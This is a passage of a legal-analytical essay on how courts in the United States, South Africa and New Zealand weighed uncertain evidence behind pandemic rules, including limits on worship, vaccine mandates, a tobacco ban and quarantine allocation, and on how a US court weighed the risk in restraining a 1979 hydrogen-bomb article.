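Early in the pandemic, many American judges relied on a case from a much earlier smallpox epidemic. Parmet (2020), in *Rediscovering Jacobson in the Era of COVID-19*, recounts that smallpox returned to the United States in 1900 and had killed 284 people in Massachusetts by 1902. In February 1902, the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered all residents who had not been vaccinated since March 1897 to be vaccinated. Adults who refused faced a five-dollar fine. Henning Jacobson, a Swedish-born minister, refused because he believed that earlier vaccinations had harmed him and one of his sons. His fear had some basis, since the vaccine caused far more complications than most modern ones and the serum was not sterile.

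In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold Henning Jacobson's conviction for refusing smallpox vaccination. The trial court had excluded all his evidence about the dangers of vaccination. Justice Harlan knew that some doctors thought vaccination useless or harmful, but he wrote that the legislature, not a judge or jury, had to choose between medical theories. A court could intervene only if a health law had "no real or substantial relation" to its aim or beyond all question invaded constitutional rights. He added that officials might go so far beyond what safety required that judges would have to step in.

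Harlan deferred to the state on a familiar disease and a remedy that most doctors had trusted for nearly a century, so his opinion in *Jacobson* offers limited support for acting on a speculative danger. But in April 2020 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the opinion very broadly and let Texas ban abortions as a pandemic measure. 600 Camp's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (2020) quotes the court's conclusion that a state facing a "society-threatening epidemic" may curtail constitutional rights if its measures meet Harlan's test. On this reading, an emergency replaces the usual levels of scrutiny with one weak test. About two weeks later another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, disagreed and said that *Jacobson* was not "an absolute blank check".

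### Four emergency orders

The Supreme Court then received a series of requests to suspend limits on worship while lawsuits against them continued. Four of its orders show how its approach changed:

| Date | Rule | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2020 | California: services limited to 25% of the building's capacity and at most 100 people | Stayed in force | 5–4 |
| 25 November 2020 | New York: at most 10 or 25 people, depending on the zone | Blocked | 5–4 |
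| 5 February 2021 | California: no indoor services where infections were highest | Blocked, but a 25% cap and a ban on singing stayed in force | 6–3 |
| 9 April 2021 | California: gatherings at home limited to three households | Blocked for religious gatherings | 5–4 |

The worshippers relied on the First Amendment, which protects the free exercise of religion as well as speech. Courts usually review a law leniently if it treats religious and secular conduct alike, but they apply strict scrutiny if it treats religion worse. The outcome therefore depended heavily on which secular activities the justices compared with worship.

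### May 2020: room for officials to act

In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), a California church asked the U.S. Supreme Court to let it hold Pentecost services without the state's attendance cap. The majority issued no joint opinion, but Chief Justice Roberts explained his vote. He noted that COVID-19 had killed more than 100,000 Americans, that there was no vaccine or effective treatment, and that people without symptoms could infect others unknowingly.

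California relied on general evidence that large groups who stay close together for a long time are more likely to infect each other. The state restricted lectures, concerts and plays at least as strictly as worship services. It left grocery stores, banks and laundromats freer because people neither gather in large groups there nor stay close together for long. Roberts cited no figures on how many people had caught the virus in church. He thought officials must have especially broad latitude in "areas fraught with medical and scientific uncertainties", and he cited *Jacobson* for the principle that public health is mainly the responsibility of elected officials. To get an emergency injunction, the church also had to show that its right was "indisputably clear".

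Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, compared the church instead with offices, restaurants, supermarkets and hair salons, which had no 25% cap. The church had offered to follow the same distancing and hygiene rules. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fighting the virus but thought it had given no good reason for treating the church differently. Roberts's explanation fits a grocery store well but does not fit an office, where people may share a room all day.

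### November 2020: ten people in a thousand-seat church

New York drew red zones around outbreaks and orange zones around the red ones. A service in a red zone could have no more than ten people or 25% of capacity, whichever was lower, so every building with room for more than 40 people had the same limit of ten. In orange zones the limit was 25 people or 33% of capacity. The Catholic diocese of Brooklyn and Agudath Israel, an Orthodox Jewish organisation, challenged the fixed caps in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*.

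New York offered more evidence than California had in May. Its director of epidemiology submitted a statement on how the virus spreads, and the American Medical Association told the court that religious services combine every major risk factor because people talk and sing close together indoors for a long time. Confirmed infections had risen from around 700 a day at the end of the summer to more than 4,800. The trial judge found that officials had based the rules on science.

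The U.S. Supreme Court still blocked the caps. The majority accepted that judges are not public health experts but compared the caps with what New York allowed elsewhere. In red zones, "essential" businesses, including acupuncture clinics and campsites, could admit as many people as they liked, and in orange zones even non-essential ones could. A health official had testified that one large Brooklyn store might have hundreds of shoppers in a day. The governor had said that factories and schools had spread the virus, yet the state treated them less strictly than churches.

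Because of this difference, the majority applied strict scrutiny and found two gaps in New York's case. The state had no evidence that the churches and synagogues in the case had spread the virus, although they had held services for months at 25% or 33% of capacity. It also had not shown why a limit based on building size would fail. Almost all of the 26 affected churches could seat at least 500 people, and two could seat more than 1,000.

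The first gap is less telling than it looks. Officials often cannot find out where people caught the virus, as in Germany, so a lack of known outbreaks does not show that services were safe. New York could also have defended a fixed cap with some arithmetic. Suppose that one person in 200 is infected. The chance that at least one infected person attends is

*1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5%*

for ten worshippers, and

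*1 − 0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 71%*

for 250, a quarter of a thousand-seat church. A limit based on capacity keeps people apart but lets a large church take a much bigger chance of admitting the virus at all.

But the same arithmetic applies to a store with hundreds of shoppers, so New York still had to explain why shopping was safer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought it had, because shoppers do not sit and sing together for an hour. She also pointed out that the state had closed cinemas and concert halls completely, so it treated worship better than the most similar activities. The majority found it "hard to believe" that more than ten people in a thousand-seat church posed a greater risk than many things New York allowed, but did not discuss the medical evidence on singing and prolonged contact.

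### Why the result changed

Some commentators attribute the shift to a change in the Court's membership, according to The Regulatory Review's *Religious Freedom or Pandemic Safety?* (2021). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had cast the fifth vote for California in May, died in September, and Amy Coney Barrett took her seat. The other eight justices divided the same way in both cases, which supports this explanation.

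But New York's rule was also much harsher. Roberts thought the fixed caps seemed "unduly restrictive" and might well be unconstitutional. The governor had just moved the affected areas into a milder zone, where churches could fill half their seats, so Roberts saw no need for an urgent order and dissented. The majority replied that the governor could move the areas back at any time. If he had done so, Roberts might have joined the four justices who had dissented in May in blocking the caps, even if Ginsburg had still been on the court.

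Justice Neil Gorsuch added that Roberts's reason for deference in May, when the pandemic was about three months old, no longer applied in November because officials had had time to learn. Germany's Constitutional Court later took a similar view of old forecasts, though it asked whether the legislature could have obtained better evidence.

Gorsuch also tried to narrow *Jacobson*. He argued that Harlan had applied something like rational-basis review to a law that people could avoid by paying a small fine or proving that they qualified for an exemption, and had not suspended stricter tests for other rights. No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, but the majority applied strict scrutiny in the middle of an epidemic and so rejected the Fifth Circuit's approach in practice, at least for religion.

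### February 2021: California's four reasons

By winter, California had divided its rules into tiers. The strictest tier, which covered most of the state, banned indoor worship but let most shops open at 25% of capacity and some other businesses at 50% or more. Worshippers could still meet outdoors in any number.

Two public health experts explained the difference in written testimony. James Watt, who was in charge of communicable diseases at the state health department, said epidemiologists broadly agree that the virus spreads more easily at indoor gatherings of people from different households. George Rutherford, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, added that long meetings, singing and loud speech raise the risk, whereas shoppers stay farther apart and spend less time near each other.

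In the U.S. Supreme Court's *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2021), Gorsuch took the state's argument apart into four reasons. He did not deny that each might increase the risk, but he named secular activities with the same feature and milder rules that California had not shown to be inadequate:

| California's reason | Freer activities | Milder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Many households mix | Crowded train stations and checkout queues | A limit on numbers |
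| People come close together | Hairdressing, manicures and bus travel | Distancing, masks and plastic screens |
| Services last a long time | Lingering in malls, salons and bus terminals | A limit on their length |
| People sing | Work in film and television studios | One masked singer behind a screen |

Justices Thomas and Alito joined him, and Barrett and Kavanaugh agreed except about singing. Roberts supplied the sixth vote against the indoor ban because California's decision that nobody could safely worship in even the largest cathedral suggested to him that officials had not properly considered the worshippers' interests. But he saw no basis for overriding the officials' judgment on singing.

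The singing ban survived because nobody had established whether studios were exempt from it. Barrett and Kavanaugh thought the churches first had to show that studios were exempt, since a ban that applied to everyone would face only weak review. Gaps in the evidence therefore counted against the churches until they proved unequal treatment, and against the state after that. The court gave no reason for keeping the 25% cap, which also applied to most shops.

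A weakness of Gorsuch's method is that he considered the four risk factors one at a time, when California's case was that worship combines them. Bus passengers sit close to strangers but don't usually sing, and shoppers queue at a checkout for minutes rather than hours. California could have met his objection by estimating the combined risk of a worship service and that of the activities it allowed, but its experts mostly described which was riskier without estimating by how much.

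### April 2021: prayer meetings and hair salons

California also limited private gatherings, religious or not, to three households. People who wanted to hold larger prayer and Bible study meetings at home asked for an exception. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), the majority turned the earlier orders into a general method for using a comparator, an activity of similar risk that the rule leaves freer:

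1. Identify the interest behind the rule, here reducing the spread of the virus.
2. Find any secular activity that the rule treats better and that poses a comparable risk to that interest. The reasons why people gather do not matter.
3. If there is one, apply strict scrutiny, even if the state restricts other secular activities just as severely as worship.
4. Where the state allows the secular activity with precautions, make it prove that worship is more dangerous even with the same precautions. Otherwise it must allow worship on those terms.

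The majority compared worship at home with shops, hair salons, cinemas and indoor restaurants, all of which could bring together more than three households. California had presented uncontested expert testimony that homes were riskier because social visits last longer and involve more conversation, houses are smaller and less well ventilated, and people at home are less likely to wear masks or keep their distance, which officials can hardly check. The majority wrote that the lower court had not found shops and salons less risky. It also thought the state should have explained why worshippers could not meet safely at home with the precautions used elsewhere. The lower court had said only that these precautions might not "translate readily" to the home.

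A comparison with invented numbers shows what this demands. Suppose that the same number of people meet in a salon and in a living room, and that each person's exposure depends on

*minutes together × mask factor ÷ ventilation*

Masks halve exposure, so the mask factor is 0.5 with masks and 1 without. The salon replaces its air four times as fast as the house.

| Setting | Calculation | Relative exposure |
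|---|---|---|
| Hair salon, one hour, masks | 60 × 0.5 ÷ 4 | 7.5 |
| Bible study, two hours, no masks | 120 × 1 ÷ 1 | 120 |
| Bible study, one hour, masks | 60 × 0.5 ÷ 1 | 30 |

The ordinary Bible study is 16 times as risky as the salon, but *Tandon* requires the state to start from the last row, where the Bible study is four times as risky and the whole difference comes from ventilation. If the state can prove that difference, it has an argument for stricter treatment, though worshippers might remove the difference by opening the windows.

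This part of the method seems fair when people will follow the precautions. It is harder to apply to private homes, where the state's experts expected many people to ignore them. If worshippers keep to one hour but don't wear masks, the figure doubles to 60. A test that compares activities "even when the same precautions are applied" makes it hard for a court to account for this, though the state might still argue that a precaution it cannot enforce is not an adequate alternative.

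### Kagan's objection and the majority's reply

Justice Elena Kagan dissented in both 2021 cases, joined by Justices Breyer and Sotomayor. In February she accused the majority of "armchair epidemiology". California had applied the same rules to worship services, political meetings, lectures and plays, which its experts considered about equally risky. More than 3,500 residents had died in the previous week, and hospitals were nearly full. The majority did not explain in its short order whether it disbelieved the scientists or thought even the best science had to give way, so officials could not tell which rules would survive.

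In April she argued that the obvious comparison for a religious gathering at home was a secular gathering at home, which California also limited to three households. She accused the majority of ignoring the record, since the lower court had given three reasons why shops and salons were safer, based on testimony that the worshippers did not dispute.

Gorsuch gave the majority's best answer in February. He argued that officials will almost always have experts on their side in a dispute over public health, so strict scrutiny would protect nobody if judges deferred to them. Roberts, who was more willing to defer, agreed that deference has limits because judges are responsible for protecting rights. Judges do not need to know more epidemiology than the experts to notice that a state allows one activity and forbids a similar one, and to ask the state to explain the difference.

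But someone still has to decide which activities are similar, which is partly a scientific judgment. Kagan had the stronger argument on shops and salons, because the only expert testimony supported California. The majority's other examples are harder for her to answer. By April people could eat in restaurants, presumably without masks and often for an hour or more, and her dissent mentioned neither restaurants nor cinemas.

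The court's haste made such comparisons harder to check. The Volokh Conspiracy's *SCOTUS Grants Injunction in Tandon v. Newsom* reports that the justices ruled about nine hours after receiving the last written arguments. Take Care (2021), a legal blog, criticised the court for changing the law on religious liberty through emergency orders, without full briefing or a hearing.

Exemptions can also count against a rule under the comparator method. Germany's Constitutional Court counted exemptions in favour of the pandemic curfew because they softened its effect, but in *Tandon* the many exceptions in California's rules triggered strict scrutiny. If a legislature exempts an activity because banning it would be too burdensome, worshippers can cite that activity as a comparator unless the legislature also shows that it is less dangerous. This rule comes from religious freedom law, and American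 courts apply different tests to limits on speech and ordinary business.

### When the evidence is beside the point

A rule can also fail before a court weighs any evidence, if the body that made it lacked the power to do so. In November 2021 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an emergency rule requiring employers with at least 100 workers to make sure that their staff either got vaccinated or took a weekly test and wore a mask. The rule covered about 84 million people. OSHA estimated that in six months it would save more than 6,500 lives, about one for every 13,000 workers covered, and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalisations.

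OSHA had much better evidence than most of the governments that had restricted worship. It cited hundreds of reports of workplace outbreaks, in offices and shops as well as factories, and studies showing that vaccines, tests and masks worked. The three dissenters considered this evidence more than enough under the statute, which makes the agency's findings conclusive if substantial evidence supports them.

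In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court suspended the rule without disputing any of this. The Court expects Congress to speak clearly when giving an agency power over matters of vast economic and political significance. The law that created OSHA in 1970 authorised it to set workplace safety standards, which the majority read as covering dangers that come from the job, not a virus people also catch at home, at school and at sporting events. The majority therefore declined to weigh the lives saved against the costs, which it considered a task for elected representatives. The dissenters answered that OSHA had long regulated fire and unsafe drinking water, which also threaten people outside work.

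The rule's scope also mattered, but only as evidence of whether OSHA had the power to make it. The majority objected that lifeguards faced the same requirements as medics and meatpackers. It said OSHA could regulate laboratories that handle the virus, or especially crowded workplaces, because those jobs themselves create a special danger.

On the same day, the justices ruled on a stricter federal rule that required health workers to be vaccinated, with no testing option. They allowed it by five votes to four and rejected OSHA's rule by six to three, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Nixes OSHA Vaccine-Or-Test Mandate But Okays Healthcare Worker Vaccine Mandate* (2022). The health-worker rule applied to facilities in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, and the majority found that Congress had let the health department set conditions to protect their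 patients. Justice Thomas disagreed because he thought Congress would have specifically authorised a vaccine mandate if it had wanted one, as Howe (2022) summarises in *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement for large workplaces*.

The Cambridge health board could require vaccination in 1902 because a Massachusetts statute expressly let local boards do so. OSHA lacked that power, and only Congress could grant it, however many lives the agency estimated its rule would save.

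## South Africa's tobacco ban and New Zealand's border lottery

Three pandemic rules in South Africa and New Zealand failed in court because of gaps in the evidence. Nobody seriously disputed that COVID-19 was dangerous, but the governments had trouble showing that each rule reduced the danger, or that a less harsh rule would not have worked as well.

### Why South Africa banned cigarettes

South Africa banned the sale of tobacco and vaping products when it went into lockdown in late March 2020. Only Botswana and India did the same. In April the president said sales would resume on 1 May, but six days after his statement Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, the minister in charge of the disaster rules, announced that the ban would continue. It lasted until 17 August.

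The minister's less important reason was that some smokers share lit cigarettes and might pass on the virus. Her main reason was that smokers seemed to fall more seriously ill, so fewer smokers might mean fewer patients in intensive care. South Africa had about 3,300 intensive care beds, and one official estimate put the need at the peak between 4,000 and 14,000. She also offered a calculation. If 1% of the country's 8 million smokers caught the virus, and 5% of those needed intensive care, the number of patients would be

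*8,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 4,000*

which would fill every bed in the country.

### The first challenge: rationality review

In *Fair-Trade Independent Tobacco Association v President of the Republic of South Africa* (2020), a trade association challenged the tobacco ban in the High Court of South Africa in Pretoria. Its lawyer told the judges that the case was not about constitutional rights and argued only that the ban was irrational. The three judges, who ruled on 26 June, therefore asked only whether the ban was rationally connected to saving lives and protecting hospitals. This test did not require the minister to choose the best or mildest measure.

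The minister cited research in which smokers were 1.4 times as likely as non-smokers to have severe symptoms, and 2.4 times as likely to need intensive care or a ventilator or to die. The association cited studies that found no link, and others that suggested nicotine might protect people. The judges declined to decide which research was better. They ruled for the minister because her material gave her a rational basis for the ban, although the science was unfinished.

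The Disaster Management Act also required measures to be "necessary". The judges read this as "reasonably necessary" and held that a rational connection was enough, so the requirement gave the association no extra protection.

### The second challenge: the rights test

British American Tobacco sued in Cape Town together with farmers, shopkeepers and smokers, citing constitutional rights including dignity, control over one's own body, freedom of trade and property. The minister lifted the ban while the judges were considering the case, but they ruled anyway. DispatchLIVE's *Lockdown cigarette ban 'does not withstand constitutional scrutiny', says WC high court* (2020) reported that on 11 December they found the ban unconstitutional and unnecessary.

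The government appealed and lost unanimously in the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa's *Minister of Cooperative Governance and Traditional Affairs v British American Tobacco* (2022). Under the rights test, the minister had to justify the ban. South African courts do not always insist on data for this and may accept reasonable inferences. But a state without data loses if strong evidence points the other way. To support her argument about intensive care, the minister had to show that:

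1. smoking makes COVID-19 more severe;
2. giving up for as long as the ban lasts undoes some of that harm;
3. the ban materially reduces the number of smokers;
4. this frees enough intensive care beds to help hospitals cope.

The two courts treated similar evidence very differently:

| Evidence | Rationality review, June 2020 | Rights test, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of smoking and severity | A sufficient basis for the ban, though disputed | Too "mixed and inconclusive" to prove the link |
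| Effect of giving up for a short time | Not considered separately | No evidence that it made the disease milder |
| Illicit sales | The ban worked, because some smokers gave up | The ban failed, because most kept buying |
| Milder measures | Irrelevant | A public awareness campaign or a temporary tax |

### What a short ban could achieve

The minister's case was weakest on whether quitting for a short time would help. Doctors on both sides agreed that smoking damages the lungs over years. One of her experts suggested that quitting might reverse a change in ACE-2 receptors, the proteins through which the virus enters cells. But he conceded that no data showed quitting made COVID-19 milder, and the studies he cited, as the challengers' lung specialist pointed out, had found the reversal only in people who had stopped for at least a year. Another of the minister's experts, a research psychologist,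 thought it "logical" that stopping would help the lungs. A ban of a few months could therefore be useless even if smokers were in much greater danger than other people.

The figure of 4,000 patients did not help with this, because it was an estimate of how many smokers would need a bed, not of how many beds the ban would free. The minister's economist expected 10% to 15% of smokers to quit because of the ban. Suppose that 15% did, and that their risk of needing intensive care fell at once from 2.4 times a non-smoker's to the same level. The ban would then free

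*4,000 × 0.15 × (1 − 1/2.4) ≈ 350*

beds, about a tenth of the country's supply. If a few months without cigarettes made no difference to the risk, it would free none. The challengers estimated that the ban would keep about 16 patients out of intensive care. The court did not need their estimate, because the minister's lawyers had admitted that the 1% infection rate in her calculation was only illustrative. The model that a Canadian court accepted in the Newfoundland travel case was more useful because it compared infections with and without the ban.

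### Illicit sales

Both courts had a University of Cape Town online survey from late April and early May 2020. About 16% of the smokers who answered had given up, and 90% of the others had bought cigarettes since the lockdown began, so

*0.84 × 0.90 ≈ 0.76*

or about three quarters of all respondents had bought them illegally. In another study, from the first four weeks of lockdown, only about 12% of smokers had been able to buy any. The Pretoria judges cited this as a sign that the ban worked. The appeal judges gave it little weight because smokers had stocked up beforehand and might not yet have needed to buy.

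The minister's economist explained that people would quit smoking because smuggled cigarettes cost so much more. The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa called it "constitutionally perverse" to defend a ban by relying on black-market prices. A temporary tax could have raised the legal price to the same level, and the state could have spent the revenue on intensive care beds.

The appeal court was probably too dismissive here. If 10% to 15% of smokers quit, that is 0.8 to 1.2 million people, and bans on goods often work partly by raising their price. The judges did not discuss whether smugglers might have undercut the taxed price. They wrote that about 90% of smokers had continued to smoke, but in the survey that figure was the share of continuing smokers who had bought cigarettes. The gap in the medical evidence was more damaging, because if quitting briefly didn't help, the ban would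 have freed no hospital beds even if every smoker had obeyed it.

The court was also inconsistent about later evidence. It held that whether the ban was necessary was an objective question that did not depend on what the minister believed. Yet it discounted five studies linking smoking to severe disease, partly because they came out after she made the regulation, so she could not have considered them.

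The outcomes differed partly because the courts applied different tests and partly because the second group of challengers had better evidence. In Pretoria, the association called the calculation of 4,000 patients fanciful but offered no facts against it. In Cape Town, the challengers brought a lung specialist and economists. The test determined how the judges used the evidence. Under rationality review, the fact that some smokers had quit was enough to show that the ban helped. Under the rights test, the minister also had to show that hospitals would benefit enough to justify the loss of rights.

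The appeal court also overruled the June 2020 decision. The court read "necessary" in the Disaster Management Act as "strictly necessary", so the ban exceeded the minister's powers as well. Future challengers can use this stricter reading even without arguing that a rule violates their rights.

### New Zealand's quarantine hotels

New Zealand had much better evidence for its border quarantine. The government tried to eliminate every outbreak and keep travellers from starting new ones. From April 2020 until early 2022, it made nearly everyone who arrived, including citizens, stay in a state-run quarantine hotel, at first for 14 days. Citizens have a right to enter their country, but for much of that time there were too few rooms. Grounded Kiwis, a group representing New Zealanders affected by the restrictions, challenged the system as it operated from September to December 2021.

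The High Court of New Zealand's *Grounded Kiwis Group Incorporated v Minister of Health* (2022) reports modelling from the start of the pandemic, which projected that if the virus spread uncontrolled, at least 12,600 to 33,000 people would die and patients would need around ten times the available intensive care capacity on the worst day. Justice Mallon compared this with Scotland, which has a similar population and had recorded 9,562 deaths by the end of November 2021. She wrote that Scotland's toll was within the modelled range. It is somewhat below that range, but Scotland had not let the virus spread freely.

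The limit on rooms had more practical causes. By late 2021 the government had contracts for 6,368 rooms in 33 hotels, but could use only about 4,000 a fortnight. Some rooms were taken up by staff and equipment, some had poor ventilation, and some were needed for infected residents of New Zealand. More than 5,500 people worked in the hotels. Officials considered campervans, cruise ships, motels and a village built for temporary workers, but rejected them for reasons such as cost, inadequate facilities and a shortage of staff. They did not want to lower their standards, because lapses by security guards at quarantine hotels in Australia had caused a large outbreak.

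Grounded Kiwis mostly accepted quarantine but argued that seven days with an extra test would have been enough. A modelling study from April 2021 supported this argument, estimating that 14 days of quarantine reduced the risk from a traveller by 96% to 100%, and that seven days with symptom checks and a test on day five or six reduced it by 97% to 100%.

Justice Mallon still accepted the 14-day rule, which the government kept until November 2021. With the Delta variant, about 5% of infected people would test positive only after roughly eight days, and other variants were circulating. One missed case could start an outbreak in a population that had almost no virus. She held that the government was entitled to be cautious and did not have to spend limited resources collecting its own data about a shorter stay. She also rejected self-isolation at home. New Zealand had tried it for travellers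 in early 2020, and later modelling suggested it had cut transmission by only 35%.

### Why the lottery failed

At first, people booked rooms on a first-come, first-served website. Rooms disappeared within seconds, and some people used computer code to get them. In September 2021 the government introduced a "virtual lobby", in which people logged in at a set time and the system put them in random order. On 20 September, 31,900 people queued for 3,200 rooms, so only about one in ten could get one. People who had already waited months had no better chance in the next draw.

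The court lists eight draws up to 18 November. If each person in the queue wanted one room, the chance of losing ranged from about 90% in the worst draws to 74% in the last. Someone who entered all eight and lost every time had bad luck with a probability of

*0.900 × 0.881 × 0.868 × 0.881 × 0.902 × 0.788 × 0.752 × 0.740 ≈ 0.24*

or about one in four. This ignores families sharing a room, but it shows how a lottery with frequent draws can still leave many people stranded for months.

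The public health evidence could not justify this part of the system, because the choice of which traveller gets a room does not change the number of arrivals and so barely affects the risk of an outbreak. The government had to show that no fairer way of allocating rooms was reasonably available, and Justice Mallon found that it had not done so. The website could have prioritised citizens or people who had waited longer. From late 2020, officials repeatedly proposed reserving most rooms for New Zealanders, but the government never did so on the website.

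There was a separate emergency route, but its narrow criteria did not include how long someone had been trying to return. In September 2021 officials approved 508 emergency applications and declined 497. The judge refused to set a fixed three-month limit on delays, but she found that some citizens had waited unreasonably long and that the government had no adequate way to identify them.

The deputy prime minister, Grant Robertson, defended the system as the "least worst option", according to RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster. Officials had warned that ranking every application by hand would take many staff and a lot of subjective judgement. That is a fair objection to assessing need in detail, but sorting people by citizenship or by the date they first applied would have been much simpler. The opposition National Party had suggested a points system in 2021, but the government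 ruled it out.

A fairer queue would not have brought more people home, because the number of rooms would have been the same. Geddis (2022) describes the group as having won on "one quite important point", while the court upheld quarantine itself. The court issued formal declarations in June 2022, after the government had stopped requiring citizens to quarantine in hotels.

### The vaccination order for police and soldiers

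In December 2021 New Zealand's government ordered sworn police officers and all defence staff to get two doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. Those who had not done so by 1 March 2022 faced dismissal. The government aimed to keep both services running and maintain public trust in them. Health officials had advised that no further mandates were needed to limit the spread of the virus. The order originally stated the wrong purpose, and the minister corrected it shortly before the hearing.

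In *Yardley v Minister for Workplace Relations and Safety* (2022), Justice Cooke of the New Zealand High Court set aside the vaccination order. It affected 164 unvaccinated police staff out of 15,682 (about 1%) and 115 defence staff out of 15,480 (0.7%). He accepted that COVID-19 threatened both services but found several gaps in the evidence that the order would help.

Nobody had shown that the order increased vaccination. The police already had their own vaccination policy for about 4,800 other staff, and the defence force required its regular troops to be vaccinated. The government could have replied that so few people remained unvaccinated because the order had worked. One police sergeant said he was vaccinated because he feared dismissal, but he did not make clear whether he meant under this order or under the police's own policy. The government offered no estimate of how many others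 had done the same.

It was also unclear how much two doses would reduce absences during the Omicron wave. The government's expert said two doses still protected people against serious illness but did less to stop them catching and passing on the virus. The order did not require a booster, although a separate public health mandate did. The documents contained one concrete example of infection disrupting a defence unit, a diving team whose members were all vaccinated.

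A calculation with invented infection rates shows how small the benefit might have been. Suppose that the wave would infect 40% of unvaccinated staff and 30% of vaccinated staff. Vaccinating all 164 police staff would prevent

*164 × (0.40 − 0.30) ≈ 16*

temporary absences, plus any among colleagues they would otherwise have infected. The police had already given 60 people notice of dismissal, which would remove them permanently. Justice Cooke suggested that suspending unvaccinated staff during the wave might have achieved the same aim.

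He did not reject precaution in general. A few months earlier he had upheld a vaccine mandate for airport security staff, when New Zealand was still trying to keep the virus out and the vaccine was better at preventing infection. In *Yardley* he was willing to give the government some benefit of the doubt, but it still had to provide evidence that the services were under threat and that the order would reduce that threat.

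A government can meet this standard even when the course of a virus is uncertain. Nobody could know in early 2022 exactly how Omicron would affect the police. But as employers, the police and the defence force could have estimated how many people their own policies would leave unvaccinated, and explained which work would suffer if those people fell ill. The court could reasonably count the absence of such evidence against the government.

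The government also wanted the court to use the information the minister had in November 2021, when just over 1,000 police staff had not recorded that they were vaccinated. Justice Cooke used the later figure of 164, because the deadline had not yet passed and the minister had a legal duty to keep the order under review. The South African appeal court treated later studies differently.

In *Free to Be Church Trust v Minister for COVID-19 Response* (2024), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand later held that a rule does not automatically become unlawful on the date when hindsight shows its justification ran out, but that the decision-maker must keep the rule under review as circumstances change. This principle might not have saved the vaccination order, because the police had established the figure of 164 in January, well before the March deadline.

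## The United States: the hydrogen bomb article, violent video games and TikTok

In three American cases, a government restricted information or software to prevent a harm it could not prove. Courts sided with the federal government when it stopped a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb and when it tried to end Chinese control of TikTok. They ruled against California's ban on selling violent video games to children, although dozens of studies had looked for the harm the state feared.

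### A magazine and a bomb

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy did not make the country safer. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that parts of it were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

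The government wanted a prior restraint, which is an order or licence requirement that stops speech before it is published. American courts presume that these restraints are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a very narrow exception for matters such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

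In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin thought Morland's article differed from the Pentagon Papers. He said the Pentagon Papers described events at least three years old, and the government had given no convincing reason for keeping them secret except embarrassment. In the bomb case, a statute specifically prohibited people from disclosing nuclear weapons data if they had reason to believe the disclosure would injure the United States or help a foreign country.

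### Warren's two mistakes

Warren feared that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, because that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. The magazine's side argued that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren answered that time can matter a great deal, citing Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War.

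The judge then compared the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage press freedom, but people can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or reverse a judge's error. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Because of this "disparity of risk", he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would last until a full trial.

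The comparison covers how bad each mistake would be, but not how likely. Suppose that publication raises the chance of nuclear war by one in ten million a year, and that such a war would kill 100 million people. The expected loss is

*1/10,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 10*

lives a year, which might justify removing a few technical passages. If the added chance is a thousand times smaller, the expected loss is one life a century, but Warren's argument about the two mistakes would be exactly the same. On its own, it would justify suppressing almost anything that someone could connect to nuclear war.

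Warren had evidence for part of the connection. The secretaries of state and defence told him in written statements that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread. He also reasoned that the knowledge could not be very easy to obtain, because only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the first American explosion. But his opinion contains no estimate of how much sooner publication would let another country build one, or how much that would raise the risk of war. He found that the harm would be "direct, immediate and irreparable". It might have been irreparable, but a war that depends on another government first building a weapon is not immediate in the ordinary sense.

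He also thought the order would do the magazine little harm, because people can debate nuclear policy without technical details. This underestimates the magazine's argument, because Morland was trying to show that an outsider could work out the secret, and readers could hardly judge whether he had succeeded without those details.

### Whether the secret was still secret

Morland said he had used public information. The government accepted that some of the material was public but said nobody had published the core of the article. It also argued that harmless public facts can become dangerous when combined. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government and wrote that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew the concepts.

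Other experts disagreed. A statement in *The United States vs. The Progressive* suggests that an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could reach the same ideas from public documents and ordinary reasoning. Warren considered appointing his own experts but decided they would only add to the conflicting opinions. He read the written statements himself and found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public.

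He added that it takes skill to recognise which public facts matter. A physicist had once calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which most readers could not have done. But this example also supports *The Progressive*'s case, because a government able to build a hydrogen bomb would employ people at least as skilled as a freelance writer, and they could presumably find what Morland had found.

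The order made it hard for the editors to argue this in public. Erwin Knoll, the editor, told Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979) that he could not discuss the article's contents or even confirm or deny what others had published. By then the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to public libraries in two cities.

Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered the parties ten days of mediation by a panel of weapons scientists, people from the media and a lawyer, but they did not agree to it. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, including recombinant DNA.

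### Why the case collapsed

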